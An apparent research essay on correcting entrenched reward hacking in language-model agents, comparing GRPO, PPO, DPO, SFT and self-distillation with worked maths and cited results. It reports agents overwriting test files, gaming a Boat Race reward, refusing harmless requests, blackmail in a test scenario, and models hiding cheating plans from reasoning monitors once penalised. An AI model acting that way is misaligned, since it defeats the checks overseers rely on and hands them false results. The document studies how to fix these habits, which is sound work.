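An AI agent may keep using an exploit long after the exploit stops earning reward, whereas a rat that stops getting cocaine presses the lever less within a few sessions. The agent can persist because common training methods such as GRPO learn from differences in reward between answers to the same task, so if every answer earns nothing, they have nothing to learn from. To correct the agent, a developer has to make honest work score better than the exploit, and the agent has to attempt honest work often enough for that difference to show up in training.

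Most experiments on this problem add a penalty or another fix while the exploit is still developing, so they test prevention. Few test correction, where the fix is added after the exploit is established.

### Why a dominant exploit fades slowly

Suppose the date agent overwrites the test file with probability p and otherwise repairs the function. The developer changes the scoring script so that an overwrite earns 0 and a repair earns 1. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the expected reward. If a single number θ controls the agent's choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), then:

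expected reward = p × r(exploit) + (1 − p) × r(honest)

slope with respect to θ = p(1 − p) × [r(exploit) − r(honest)]

The size of the correction is proportional to the slope, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent cheats. The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same difference in reward produces a correction about 25 times weaker. This happens because an agent that almost always cheats produces very little honest work for training to reinforce.

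The correction therefore starts slowly. In this simple model, the fall from 99% to 90% takes about seven times as long as the fall from 90% to 50%. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule for animal learning, the largest drop instead comes on the first unrewarded trial. A developer who stops a correction after a few dozen training steps with little change may be stopping too early.

The same factor appears in a more general result. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection, also describes how a model's traits change in training. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, one training step changes its average level by:

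change in trait = covariance of ω and s

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. For a yes-or-no trait such as overwriting the test file, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average ω between answers with the trait and answers without it, where p is the probability that an answer has the trait. Very common and very rare traits are therefore hard to shift. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that none of the answers showed could not become more or less common. In a language model such a trait can still change, because answers share weights, but training has little direct effect on an exploit that never appears in the samples.

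Real training makes the problem worse because it uses a limited number of samples. GRPO gives each answer in a group the advantage (r − mean)/standard deviation, so a group with equal rewards provides no training signal. If the date agent makes eight independent attempts at p = 0.99, the chance that all eight are overwrites is 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%, so only about 7.7% of groups contain both overwrites and repairs. At p = 0.5, more than 99% do. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone repair a large advantage of about +2.6, which partly compensates for its rarity. Averaged over many groups of eight, the correction at p = 0.99 is about 18 times weaker than at p = 0.5, rather than 25 times. Larger groups help, but at p = 0.99 the developer would need 69 attempts per prompt for an even chance of seeing at least one repair.

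This assumes that honest repairs always succeed. If only one in ten succeeds, a group of eight has about a 0.8% chance of containing a successful repair. In all the other groups, overwrites and failed repairs both earn 0, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them. A penalty of −1 for overwrites makes even a failed repair score better than an overwrite, which brings the share of groups the agent can learn from back up to 7.7%.

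Equal rewards can also preserve an exploit when the agent can do the task honestly. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model earned the same maximum score whether it solved the problem or supplied its own test function that ran without error. If a group of answers is half genuine solutions and half successful exploits, they all get an advantage of zero.

### When every answer loses its reward

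The closest match to extinction would be to stop rewarding the agent altogether. Under GRPO, every advantage would then be 0, so the rewards would not change the agent, however long training continued. Subtracting five points from every answer's reward would have no effect either. The behaviour might still drift if the training includes a separate term that pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself.

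Some other RL methods use a learned value baseline, which is a second model, or an extra part of the first, that predicts the reward. The advantage is then the reward minus the prediction. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, note that GRPO replaces this predictor with the comparison inside each group. Suppose the predictor has learned to predict 1 on the date task when all rewards drop to 0. Every attempt now has an advantage of −1, so training makes whatever the agent just did less likely. If the predictor then closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, its prediction after ten steps is about 0.11, and training barely discourages the agent's behaviour.

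Giving both overwrites and repairs −1 looks more like extinction, but it doesn't favour honest work. Because repairs are so unlikely, each one moves the agent much further than an overwrite does. In the two-choice model at p = 0.99, with a learning rate of 1, each overwrite lowers θ by 0.01 and each repair raises it by 0.99. Overwrites are 99 times as common, so the two effects cancel on average. The agent's behaviour may wander for a while, but in no particular direction.

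### OpenAI's goblins

A faulty reward gave several OpenAI models a harmless but stubborn habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a personality option called "Nerdy", which prompted the model to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

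OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures. Goblins tended to appear in the kind of writing that scored well, though nobody had intended to reward them.

Soubki and colleagues deliberately produced this effect, which they call hitchhiking, in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions and earned reward only for correct answers, but each prompt also contained a hint from a user. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test set. The reward was accurate, but training still reinforced following hints because doing so often led to the correct answer. Even a corrected reward can therefore strengthen traits the developer doesn't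 want.

The goblin habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the faulty reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. When developers reuse a model's outputs as SFT examples, any that contain goblins teach the habit directly. The model then mentions goblins more often, and more of those outputs may enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

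OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop is weak evidence that the habit was corrected, because retiring the personality removed the prompt that triggered it most strongly. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did after the option was removed.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so its behaviour can't show whether these changes worked. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI relied on an instruction in the prompt, and it published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the creatures. The account gives no results for models trained after the repair. The case therefore shows that a rewarded habit can spread beyond its original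 setting and persist into a later model, but not that a completed correction failed.

Filtering may not be enough. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only SFT. Two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but deleting those prompts did not. The original teacher's remaining answers were apparently enough to pass the traits on.

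*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It started with a model trained on text about owls and passed the trait down through ten generations using training data made up of numbers. Pooled over three lineages, the share of answers that showed the trait on a keyword check fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model, before the owl training, showed it in none of 300 answers. A word filter would remove nothing from data like this, so data from an affected model can look clean and still pass on a trait. Filtering words may work better on goblins, which are a habit of vocabulary, than on a trait such as blackmail.

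OpenAI could trace the cause because mentions of goblins are easy to search for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer who doesn't know which pressures are responsible may fix the wrong reward.

### Honest work has to be within reach

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the test-rewriting declined for a while before a working version took over. The failed rewrites had never earned much reward, so there was no established habit to extinguish, even though the early decline looks like extinction. The study examined how exploits develop and tested why the honest phase didn't last.

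The researchers suspected that honest solutions were earning too little reward. When they switched from medium and hard problems to easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still went back to rewriting the tests. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to rewriting the tests sooner when the limit was lower.

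A corrected agent could follow the same path. If a developer locks the test file, overwriting it stops working, and the agent may try honest repairs for a while. But if it can't fix the functions, exploiting any other hole in the scoring will earn more reward than honest work. Giving the agent easier problems during the correction might help as much as locking the file.

Çağatan and Zhao found that the agent may never try the honest option, which is an even more basic obstacle. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid games, so that language models could play them as text. In Boat Race, the agent should circle a track, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to do this, and finished with a visible score of about 22 and a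 score of about 0 on a hidden measure of real progress.

Completing laps would also have earned up to about 50 points on the visible score, so the reward already favoured honest play. But the models settled on the back-and-forth trick so early that they never completed a lap, and GRPO had no better behaviour to compare it with. A developer who repairs a reward after an exploit has become dominant could face the same problem.

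The researchers tried several standard remedies, mostly in a game where a shortcut costs points only when a supervisor is present. None of them removed the exploit:

- A version of GRPO that compares individual moves made from the same position gave the same result, because no group contained the safe route.
- A prompt that told the model to explore and to question the obvious move delayed the exploit, but the model switched to the shortcut once it had found it.
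- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits. A bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Varying individual words is different from committing to another route.

Larger models did somewhat better in the supervisor game. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the hidden score, but about 40 on the visible one. All these runs kept the faulty reward in place, so they tested prevention and can't show what removing the reward would have done.

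Directly asking the model for honest play may help more. Without any training, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored about −9 on the hidden measure in Boat Race when the prompt didn't mention the goal, and about 22 when told to complete laps. That is still less than half the maximum, but a prompt like this could produce the honest attempts that corrective training needs.

### Penalties and screening

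A developer can penalise an exploit only after detecting it. Suppose the date agent's honest repairs succeed 5% of the time and a detector catches 90% of overwrites. If successful repairs and missed overwrites each earn a reward of 1, and caught overwrites earn 0, the average reward is 0.10 for overwriting and 0.05 for honest work. Overwriting still earns twice as much, even with a fairly good detector. If a caught overwrite earns −1 instead, the average reward for overwriting falls to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, well below that for honest work.

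A harsher penalty also makes false alarms more damaging. If the detector wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, the average value of honest work falls from 0.05 to about −0.06. The agent should still prefer honest work to overwriting, but it may also learn to avoid legitimate actions that tend to set off the detector, such as opening the test file to see what the function should do.

Screening is gentler because the developer drops flagged answers from the update instead of penalising them, so false alarms waste data without punishing good work. However, it is poorly suited to an entrenched exploit. Out of 1,000 attempts at p = 0.99, 990 are overwrites and 10 are repairs. The detector removes 891 of the overwrites and misses 99, which earn full reward. Over 90% of the remaining attempts are successful cheating, so training strengthens it. Under the penalty, the same 1,000 attempts would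 push the agent towards honest work.

Even perfect screening may leave related behaviour in place. Suppose the detector flags test overwrites only when they hide a broken function. An agent that repairs the function and overwrites the tests anyway keeps its full reward, so training can still reinforce the overwriting along with the repair. Penalising all overwriting would avoid this, but only if the detector flags the overwriting itself and not just wrong answers.

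*From Rebound to Remedy* compared three interventions during training. The first used another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to judge answers and penalised those it flagged as exploiting the tests. The other two used a "shortcut" signal inside the model being trained. The researchers found this signal by writing pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, then averaging the difference in the model's internal activity. The signal was higher for an exploiting answer than for a non-exploiting one about 97% of the time. The second intervention blocked the signal while the model was writing, and the third used it to reduce the reward of suspicious answers before GRPO compared them.

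The exploit rate below is the percentage of the model's answers to new problems that exploited the tests when it could rewrite them. The researchers measured problem-solving separately, without letting the model rewrite the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: exploit rate | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: exploit rate | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
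| Signal blocked during writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward reduced by signal | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Changing the reward worked much better than blocking the signal, but the best method still left exploit rates of 15–25%. None of the three interventions restored problem-solving to the level of a model trained without the loophole. False alarms are probably not the main reason, since applying the judge penalty in training without a loophole barely changed the share of problems solved. All three interventions ran from the start of training, so the results show how far a penalty can limit an exploit, but not whether it can remove one that already appears in 99% of answers.

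A penalty can also teach the agent to avoid detection. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat in its written reasoning could stop it from stating those plans without stopping the cheating. This fits how policy gradients work, since they reinforce whatever separates unpenalised answers from penalised ones, which could be honesty or better concealment. If the agent already cheats well, leaving out an incriminating sentence may be a much smaller change than learning to do the task. The developer then sees fewer detections and loses the evidence that would show the cheating has continued.

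### Repairing the reward of a trained model

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested correction directly on models that had already trained against a scoring system learned from human preferences and had picked up bad habits, such as padding their answers or refusing harmless requests. The method doesn't require access to the original reward. It estimates what the training rewarded by training a new scorer to tell the trained model's answers from those of an earlier version.

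The researchers then split this estimated reward into many small features and looked for those that were unusually strong in known examples of exploitation. In padded answers, for instance, they found features for restating a point and adding needless caveats. They could then divide the reward into a clean part and a faulty part, and they tried four repairs:

- The first continued RL with the clean part alone, which removes the faulty reward.
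- The second also subtracted the faulty part, which penalises the exploit.
- The third set a ceiling on the faulty part and adjusted the penalty automatically to stay below it.
- The fourth sampled several answers from the model, kept the cleanest good one and used it for SFT.

Each repair improved the results. The gap in the table is the proxy reward minus the true reward, so a smaller gap means less exploitation.

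| Model | True reward | Gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Faulty reward removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Faulty reward subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Faulty reward capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| SFT on clean answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Removing the faulty reward produced most of the improvement, and penalising it added a little more. After the penalty, the model still refused about 91% of truly harmful requests, compared with about 90% before. SFT comes last on all three measures in the table, but it won the most comparisons of answer quality at equal length (71.8%, against 67.2% for subtraction), so the best repair depends partly on what the developer measures.

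The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so it can't target one that nobody has noticed. The results also don't show whether the old habits would return if the repaired models were trained further.

These habits were also far from saturated. A model that refuses 23.4% of harmless requests already accepts the other 76.6%, so p(1 − p) is about 0.18, 18 times its value at p = 0.99. The SFT repair also depends on the habit being unsaturated, because it needs at least one clean answer among the samples. If an agent cheats 99% of the time, eight samples would include a clean answer for only about 8% of prompts.

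## Do corrected examples remove an exploit better than rewards do?

When an agent almost never works honestly, a developer can write honest answers and train the agent on them. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't depend on what the agent tries. In 2026, researchers compared SFT with four other methods on exploits they had planted. They describe their technical report as ongoing work, so its figures may change.

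### Five methods against three planted exploits

The researchers took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and added a cue that pointed to one of the options. They used three kinds of cue, each for a separate exploit:

- a snippet of Python code that appeared to show which answer the grader would accept
- a block of metadata containing an answer
- the opinion of an invented authority

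They then used SFT to train models to give the answer in the cue instead of solving the question. After three passes through the data, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B gave the cued answer on 100% of test questions, and the larger GPT-OSS-20B did so on 98.5% to 100%. The models mentioned the cue in at most 0.4% of their answers, so a developer reading those answers would rarely have learned why they were wrong.

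The researchers used the same 2,000 questions to plant the exploit and to correct it. They set aside 500 others for later training and 1,031 for testing. As a second test, they used 500 school science questions from another exam, ARC-Challenge. The correction data kept the cues but gave the right answers.

The table shows how many percentage points each of the five methods took off the exploit rate, the share of questions on which the model gave the planted answer. A complete correction would lower it by about 100 points. PPO is an older RL method that limits how far each update can move the model. Self-distillation, explained below, uses the model as its own teacher.

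| Model | Cue | SFT | GRPO | PPO | Self-distillation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Grader code | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Metadata | 73.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Authority | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grader code | 93.3 | 53.1 | 49.7 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Metadata | 87.8 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Authority | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
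| GPT-OSS-20B | Grader code | 89.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | – | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Metadata | 87.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Authority | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 2.0 |

SFT worked in all nine cases, with an average drop of about 83 points. DPO worked only on GPT-OSS-20B with the metadata cue. In the other eight cases it had almost no effect, with an average drop of about 1 point.

Results for both RL methods varied widely between runs, which the averages hide. On Llama with the grader code, GRPO cut the exploit rate by 82 and 77 points in two runs and not at all in a third, although the runs differed only in their random seed. With the metadata cue, PPO cut it by 98, 96 and 32 points in three runs. In the failed runs, every answer in a group was the planted one, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. PPO usually compares each reward with a learned prediction, but the researchers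 describe the same collapse for PPO, so their version probably compared answers within a group too.

The researchers tried to produce more varied answers by raising the sampling temperature, which gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen. Qwen still gave only the planted answer in 30 groups of eight samples, even at a temperature of 2. In one test on the metadata cue, GRPO removed the exploit completely with groups of eight at a temperature of 1.5, but removed none of it with groups of 16. The researchers suggest that the extra samples diluted the signal. However, a larger group should be more likely to include an honest answer, and the results vary so much with the seed that chance could also explain the difference.

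GRPO can work on GPT-OSS-20B. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to cut a similar exploit from 70.3% to 6.6% of the questions the model could answer without a cue. Before GRPO, the model already ignored the cue on nearly a third of those questions, so there were some honest answers to reinforce. They also found that SFT corrections are often easy to reverse.

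### Why SFT pushes harder

The date agent shows why the starting point matters so much. If the agent overwrites the test file with probability p, RL's pull towards honest work is proportional to p(1 − p), as before. SFT minimises −log(1 − p), which grows as the repair becomes less likely and has slope p.

At p = 0.99, the pull is 0.99 under SFT and 0.0099 under RL, a hundredfold difference. At p = 0.5, the pull is 0.5 under SFT and 0.25 under RL. Learning rates and other settings change these ratios in practice, but SFT's pull is strongest when the agent almost always uses the exploit, which is when RL's pull is very weak.

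SFT's advantage should therefore shrink when a habit is less dominant. In the repairs by Beigi and colleagues, the habits were far from saturated and SFT reduced them least, which fits this prediction. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

SFT is known to make models forget earlier skills, which is usually a drawback but may help when the developer wants the model to forget an exploit. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that RL can match SFT on a new task while changing the model's output probabilities less, and that smaller changes go with less forgetting. The researchers who compared the five methods concede that their ranking may partly reflect known properties of those methods, since SFT overwrites earlier behaviour and their RL methods included a penalty for moving away from the exploiting model.

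Self-distillation falls between the two. In the version that *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduced, the model answers a question as usual, and a second copy of it, with an expert's worked example in its prompt, acts as the teacher. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards the teacher's. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the example helps by shifting the teacher's probability from the old behaviour to the new one.

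If the exploit is strong enough, the teacher may still give the planted answer even with the example in its prompt, leaving the student nothing better to copy. The method depends heavily on how well a model learns from examples in its prompt, which could be why it reduced the grader exploit by 70 points in Llama but only 8 in Qwen.

### How DPO's loss can fall while the exploit survives

For the date agent, each DPO pair would have a repair as the preferred answer and an overwrite as the rejected one. The loss for one pair is:

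loss = −log σ(β[log(h/e) − log(h₀/e₀)])

Here h and e are the model's current probabilities of giving the honest answer and the exploit, and h₀ and e₀ are the same probabilities before the correction. The function σ is σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting version.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of the honest answer's probability to the exploit's has grown since the start of training. If the ratio is now k times what it was, the loss is log(1 + k^(−β)). The loss therefore falls as the model improves on its starting point, even if the exploit is still much more likely than the honest answer.

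Suppose the agent can give only these two answers and starts by overwriting the file 99.99% of the time. With β = 1, training goes as follows:

| Growth in the honest-to-exploit ratio (k) | Loss | Exploit rate | Pull towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.693 | 99.99% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 99.9% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.0001 |

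By the third row, the loss has fallen by almost 99%, and a developer watching the training curve might well stop there, but the agent still overwrites the file 99 times out of 100. The pull has also dropped to a fiftieth of its starting value, because the formula weakens it as the loss approaches zero. The researchers call this margin saturation. At the same exploit rate, SFT's pull would still be 0.99.

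Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved that, in general, the preferred answer becomes at least as likely as the rejected one only when the loss falls to −log σ(βc) or below. Here c is the logarithm of the rejected answer's starting probability divided by the preferred answer's. In the example, c is about 9.2 and the required loss is 0.0001. They also tested a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on ordinary human preferences. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had originally ranked wrongly.

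Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe the region where a model can get stuck. It contains every model that prefers the honest answer more than the starting model did but still prefers the exploit overall. Their analysis also covers standard RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution there has:

log(h/e) = log(h₀/e₀) + (reward gap)/β

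If the reward gap is 2 and β is 1, even perfect RL training would raise the date agent's log ratio only from −9.2 to −7.2, leaving the overwrite far more likely. DPO and penalised RL both work best when the starting model is already nearly right, and a model with an entrenched exploit is very far from that.

Saturation probably isn't the only reason DPO failed in the comparison. The researchers tried β values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with two, five or ten passes through the data, in three combinations of model and exploit. Of those 36 settings, 35 didn't reduce the exploit rate at all and one reduced it by 0.6 points. In the example above, though, the pull at the point where the two answers become equally likely is still 57% of its starting value with β = 0.1, and about 95% with β = 0.01. A small β weakens the pull throughout training, but doesn't make it fade as training proceeds.

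DPO doesn't train on the model's current outputs, so a model could also learn to avoid the exact text of a rejected answer and still choose the planted option in different words. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, in which case the lost probability must go to other answers, which nobody has checked.

In the GPT-OSS-20B runs, the reported DPO loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the loss as written above starts at 0.693 and can't go below zero. Those runs must have used or recorded something else, so margin saturation as described here may not explain them.

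### What further training did to the corrected models

After the correction, the researchers trained the two smaller models further on MMLU or ARC-Challenge questions, which didn't target the exploit. They tried SFT, DPO and GRPO. Each entry below gives the exploit rate before and after this training, averaged over 12 combinations of model, exploit and data.

| Correction | Further SFT | Further DPO | Further GRPO |
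|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.3% → 32.7% | 47.3% → 51.5% | 40.5% → 29.9% |
| DPO | 88.7% → 36.1% | 88.7% → 95.6% | 97.5% → 92.5% |
| GRPO | 70.2% → 34.9% | 70.2% → 73.3% | 70.5% → 68.3% |
| PPO | 66.9% → 35.4% | 66.9% → 69.8% | 69.5% → 69.2% |
| Self-distillation | 81.9% → 35.5% | 81.9% → 86.2% | 89.7% → 76.2% |

On average, benign training didn't bring the exploits back, as the researchers had expected it to, though further DPO raised the rate slightly after every correction. The averages exclude GPT-OSS-20B, where DPO's one successful correction had cut the metadata exploit rate to 31%. A second round of DPO, not aimed at the exploit, raised it back to 90.5%.

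After further SFT, the exploit rate was between 33% and 36% whichever correction came first. Models that DPO had failed to correct ended up close to those that SFT had corrected, so the dedicated correction made almost no difference by that stage. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to remove most of the exploit, which suggests that the researchers had not planted it very deeply. SFT might have much more trouble removing an exploit that an agent develops over a long RL run.

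### Did SFT erase the exploit?

The researchers concluded that SFT had erased the exploit and not just suppressed it. In a control experiment, the exploit rate after SFT correction was 26% to 34%, depending on the cue, compared with 33% to 44% for models that had never had the exploit planted. The difference was not statistically significant.

This evidence is entirely behavioural. A model whose exploit had been erased would match an untrained model's exploit rate, but so could a model that still had the exploit and had learned to override it. Similarly, a rat whose learned response has been extinguished can look untrained until the setting changes.

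The results for GPT-OSS-20B are a stronger reason for doubt. Before the researchers planted the exploit, the model already gave the answer in the cue on 91.5% of questions with the grader code, 88.5% with the metadata and 98% with the authority. Planting the exploit added 2 to 10.5 points. SFT then brought the rates down to about 10%, some 80 points below where the model had started. Erasing the planted exploit alone would have returned the model to about 90%, so SFT must have taught it something new, such as to ignore cues of this kind. The smaller models could have learned the same thing, in which case their return to normal rates doesn't show whether the planted exploit is still there.

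The correction was also tested under unusually easy conditions, because it used the same questions and cues as the training that planted the exploit, with the right answers filled in. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a real developer might not know what caused an exploit, or even that the model has one.

Even on fresh questions of the same kind, the correction looks weaker than the reported average drop of about 80 points in the two smaller models. That drop should leave an exploit rate of about 20%, but the SFT-corrected models began the next stage at 47%. For one set of Qwen runs, the starting rate works out at about 73%. The larger drops may have come from questions closer to the correction data, in which case much of the correction didn't carry over to new questions from the same exam.

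### Which corrected examples work?

SFT might work because its examples show correct answers to the task the model gets wrong, or because almost any sensible training weakens a bad habit. *Correct, Don't Delete* distinguished between these explanations, but in a model with emergent misalignment rather than one that had learned an exploit.

The model had learned from a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless conversation. A judge model rated 28.5% of the trained model's coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions as clearly misaligned. *Correct, Don't Delete* then trained the misaligned model for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples. The first set contained correct answers to the medical questions the model had learned to answer badly, the second contained correct answers to other medical questions, and the third contained ordinary conversation.

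| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary conversation | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Correct answers to the original questions | 2.4% |

Training on ordinary conversation halved the problem. Training on corrected examples did better by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2), and it made no meaningful difference whether those examples covered the original questions. A developer who knows which field went wrong may therefore not need to find the individual bad examples. The repair was still incomplete, as the better of the two corrected models scored 75 for the quality of its medical answers, compared with 85.5 for the original model.

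The training losses may explain why the corrections worked better. The loss on ordinary conversation started low and barely moved, from 0.63 to 0.57, so the model had little to learn from that text. The loss on the corrected medical answers started at about 1.5 and fell to between 1.1 and 1.2. SFT changes a model most where its predictions are wrong, and training on generic data involves few of the predictions that need to change.

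The same work also tested reward hacking, but by editing the data before training, so the result is about preventing hacking rather than correcting it. Deleting a quarter of the cheating demonstrations changed the model's score on the 100-point hacking scale by only 0.2 points. Replacing those demonstrations with honest answers to the same tasks gave a score 21.0 points lower than deletion did.

That drop narrowly missed the preset target of 21.3 points, half of what the cheating data had added. The share of responses that counted as hacking fell from 71% to 39%, compared with 12% in the original model. As in the medical repair, honest answers to other tasks worked about as well as honest answers to the same tasks.

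Deletion probably does so little because the remaining demonstrations are enough to teach the habit, as seemed to happen in Engels and Nanda's work on Gemini. In the medical data, new wording alone made no clear difference. Rewording a tenth of the bad advice while keeping its errors gave a misalignment rate of 29.6%, compared with 28.5% without the rewording.

### How quickly can a model be realigned?

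Some experiments have repaired emergent misalignment with little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the grader counted only one answer as misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

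The repair also seems to work across subjects and tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models misaligned by training them on bad answers from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. They then trained each model on good answers from each of the 12 in turn. Most of these repairs brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, even when the good answers came from a different subject and task than the bad ones.

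These results concern misconduct that spread beyond the original training, and the trained behaviour itself may be harder to correct. At the end of OpenAI's repair, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training in another field mainly suppresses the spread, while training in the original field does more to reverse its cause. If an agent that cheats on code behaves well in ordinary conversation after a short repair, that would be weak evidence that it had stopped cheating.

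Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether the quick repairs are real. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

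Rao and colleagues conclude that most of the repair's apparent speed disappears once the safe and risky examples are the same length. However, their clearest evidence is about how well the repair resists new bad data, and they give no figure for how much longer a length-matched repair takes. Length could plausibly affect both speed and resistance, because a long answer gives the model more words to learn from. Training on 40 long safe examples may therefore amount to much more training than 40 short risky ones.

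*Correct, Don't Delete* helps settle part of this dispute because its medical repair matched the length of the answers across three sets of examples. Corrections kept their 12.5-point advantage over ordinary conversation, so longer answers can't account for it. The repair used about 1,700 examples, many more than the few dozen in the fastest reports, but the paper measured only the end result, so fewer examples might have achieved most of the effect. The paper also didn't test whether further training would undo the repair, and Rao and colleagues found that matching lengths mattered most in that kind of test.

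## Does a correction hold in situations it was not trained on?

Developers can correct an agent only on the prompts they have. Suppose the date agent's correction used short Python jobs, each with its test file in the same folder as the broken function. Afterwards, the agent leaves the test files alone in jobs like these. It may have learned never to overwrite tests, or to leave them alone only in short Python jobs. Both lessons produce the same behaviour on the correction prompts, so training rewards them equally.

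### "Not here" or "not at all"

A simple calculation shows how an agent can learn the narrower lesson. Suppose the log-odds of overwriting, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the sum of a general tendency g and an adjustment s that applies only in one setting. Before the correction, g is 4.6 and s is 0, so the agent overwrites the file 99% of the time in every setting. The developer then trains the agent in that one setting until it overwrites the file only 1% of the time there, a log-odds of −4.6.

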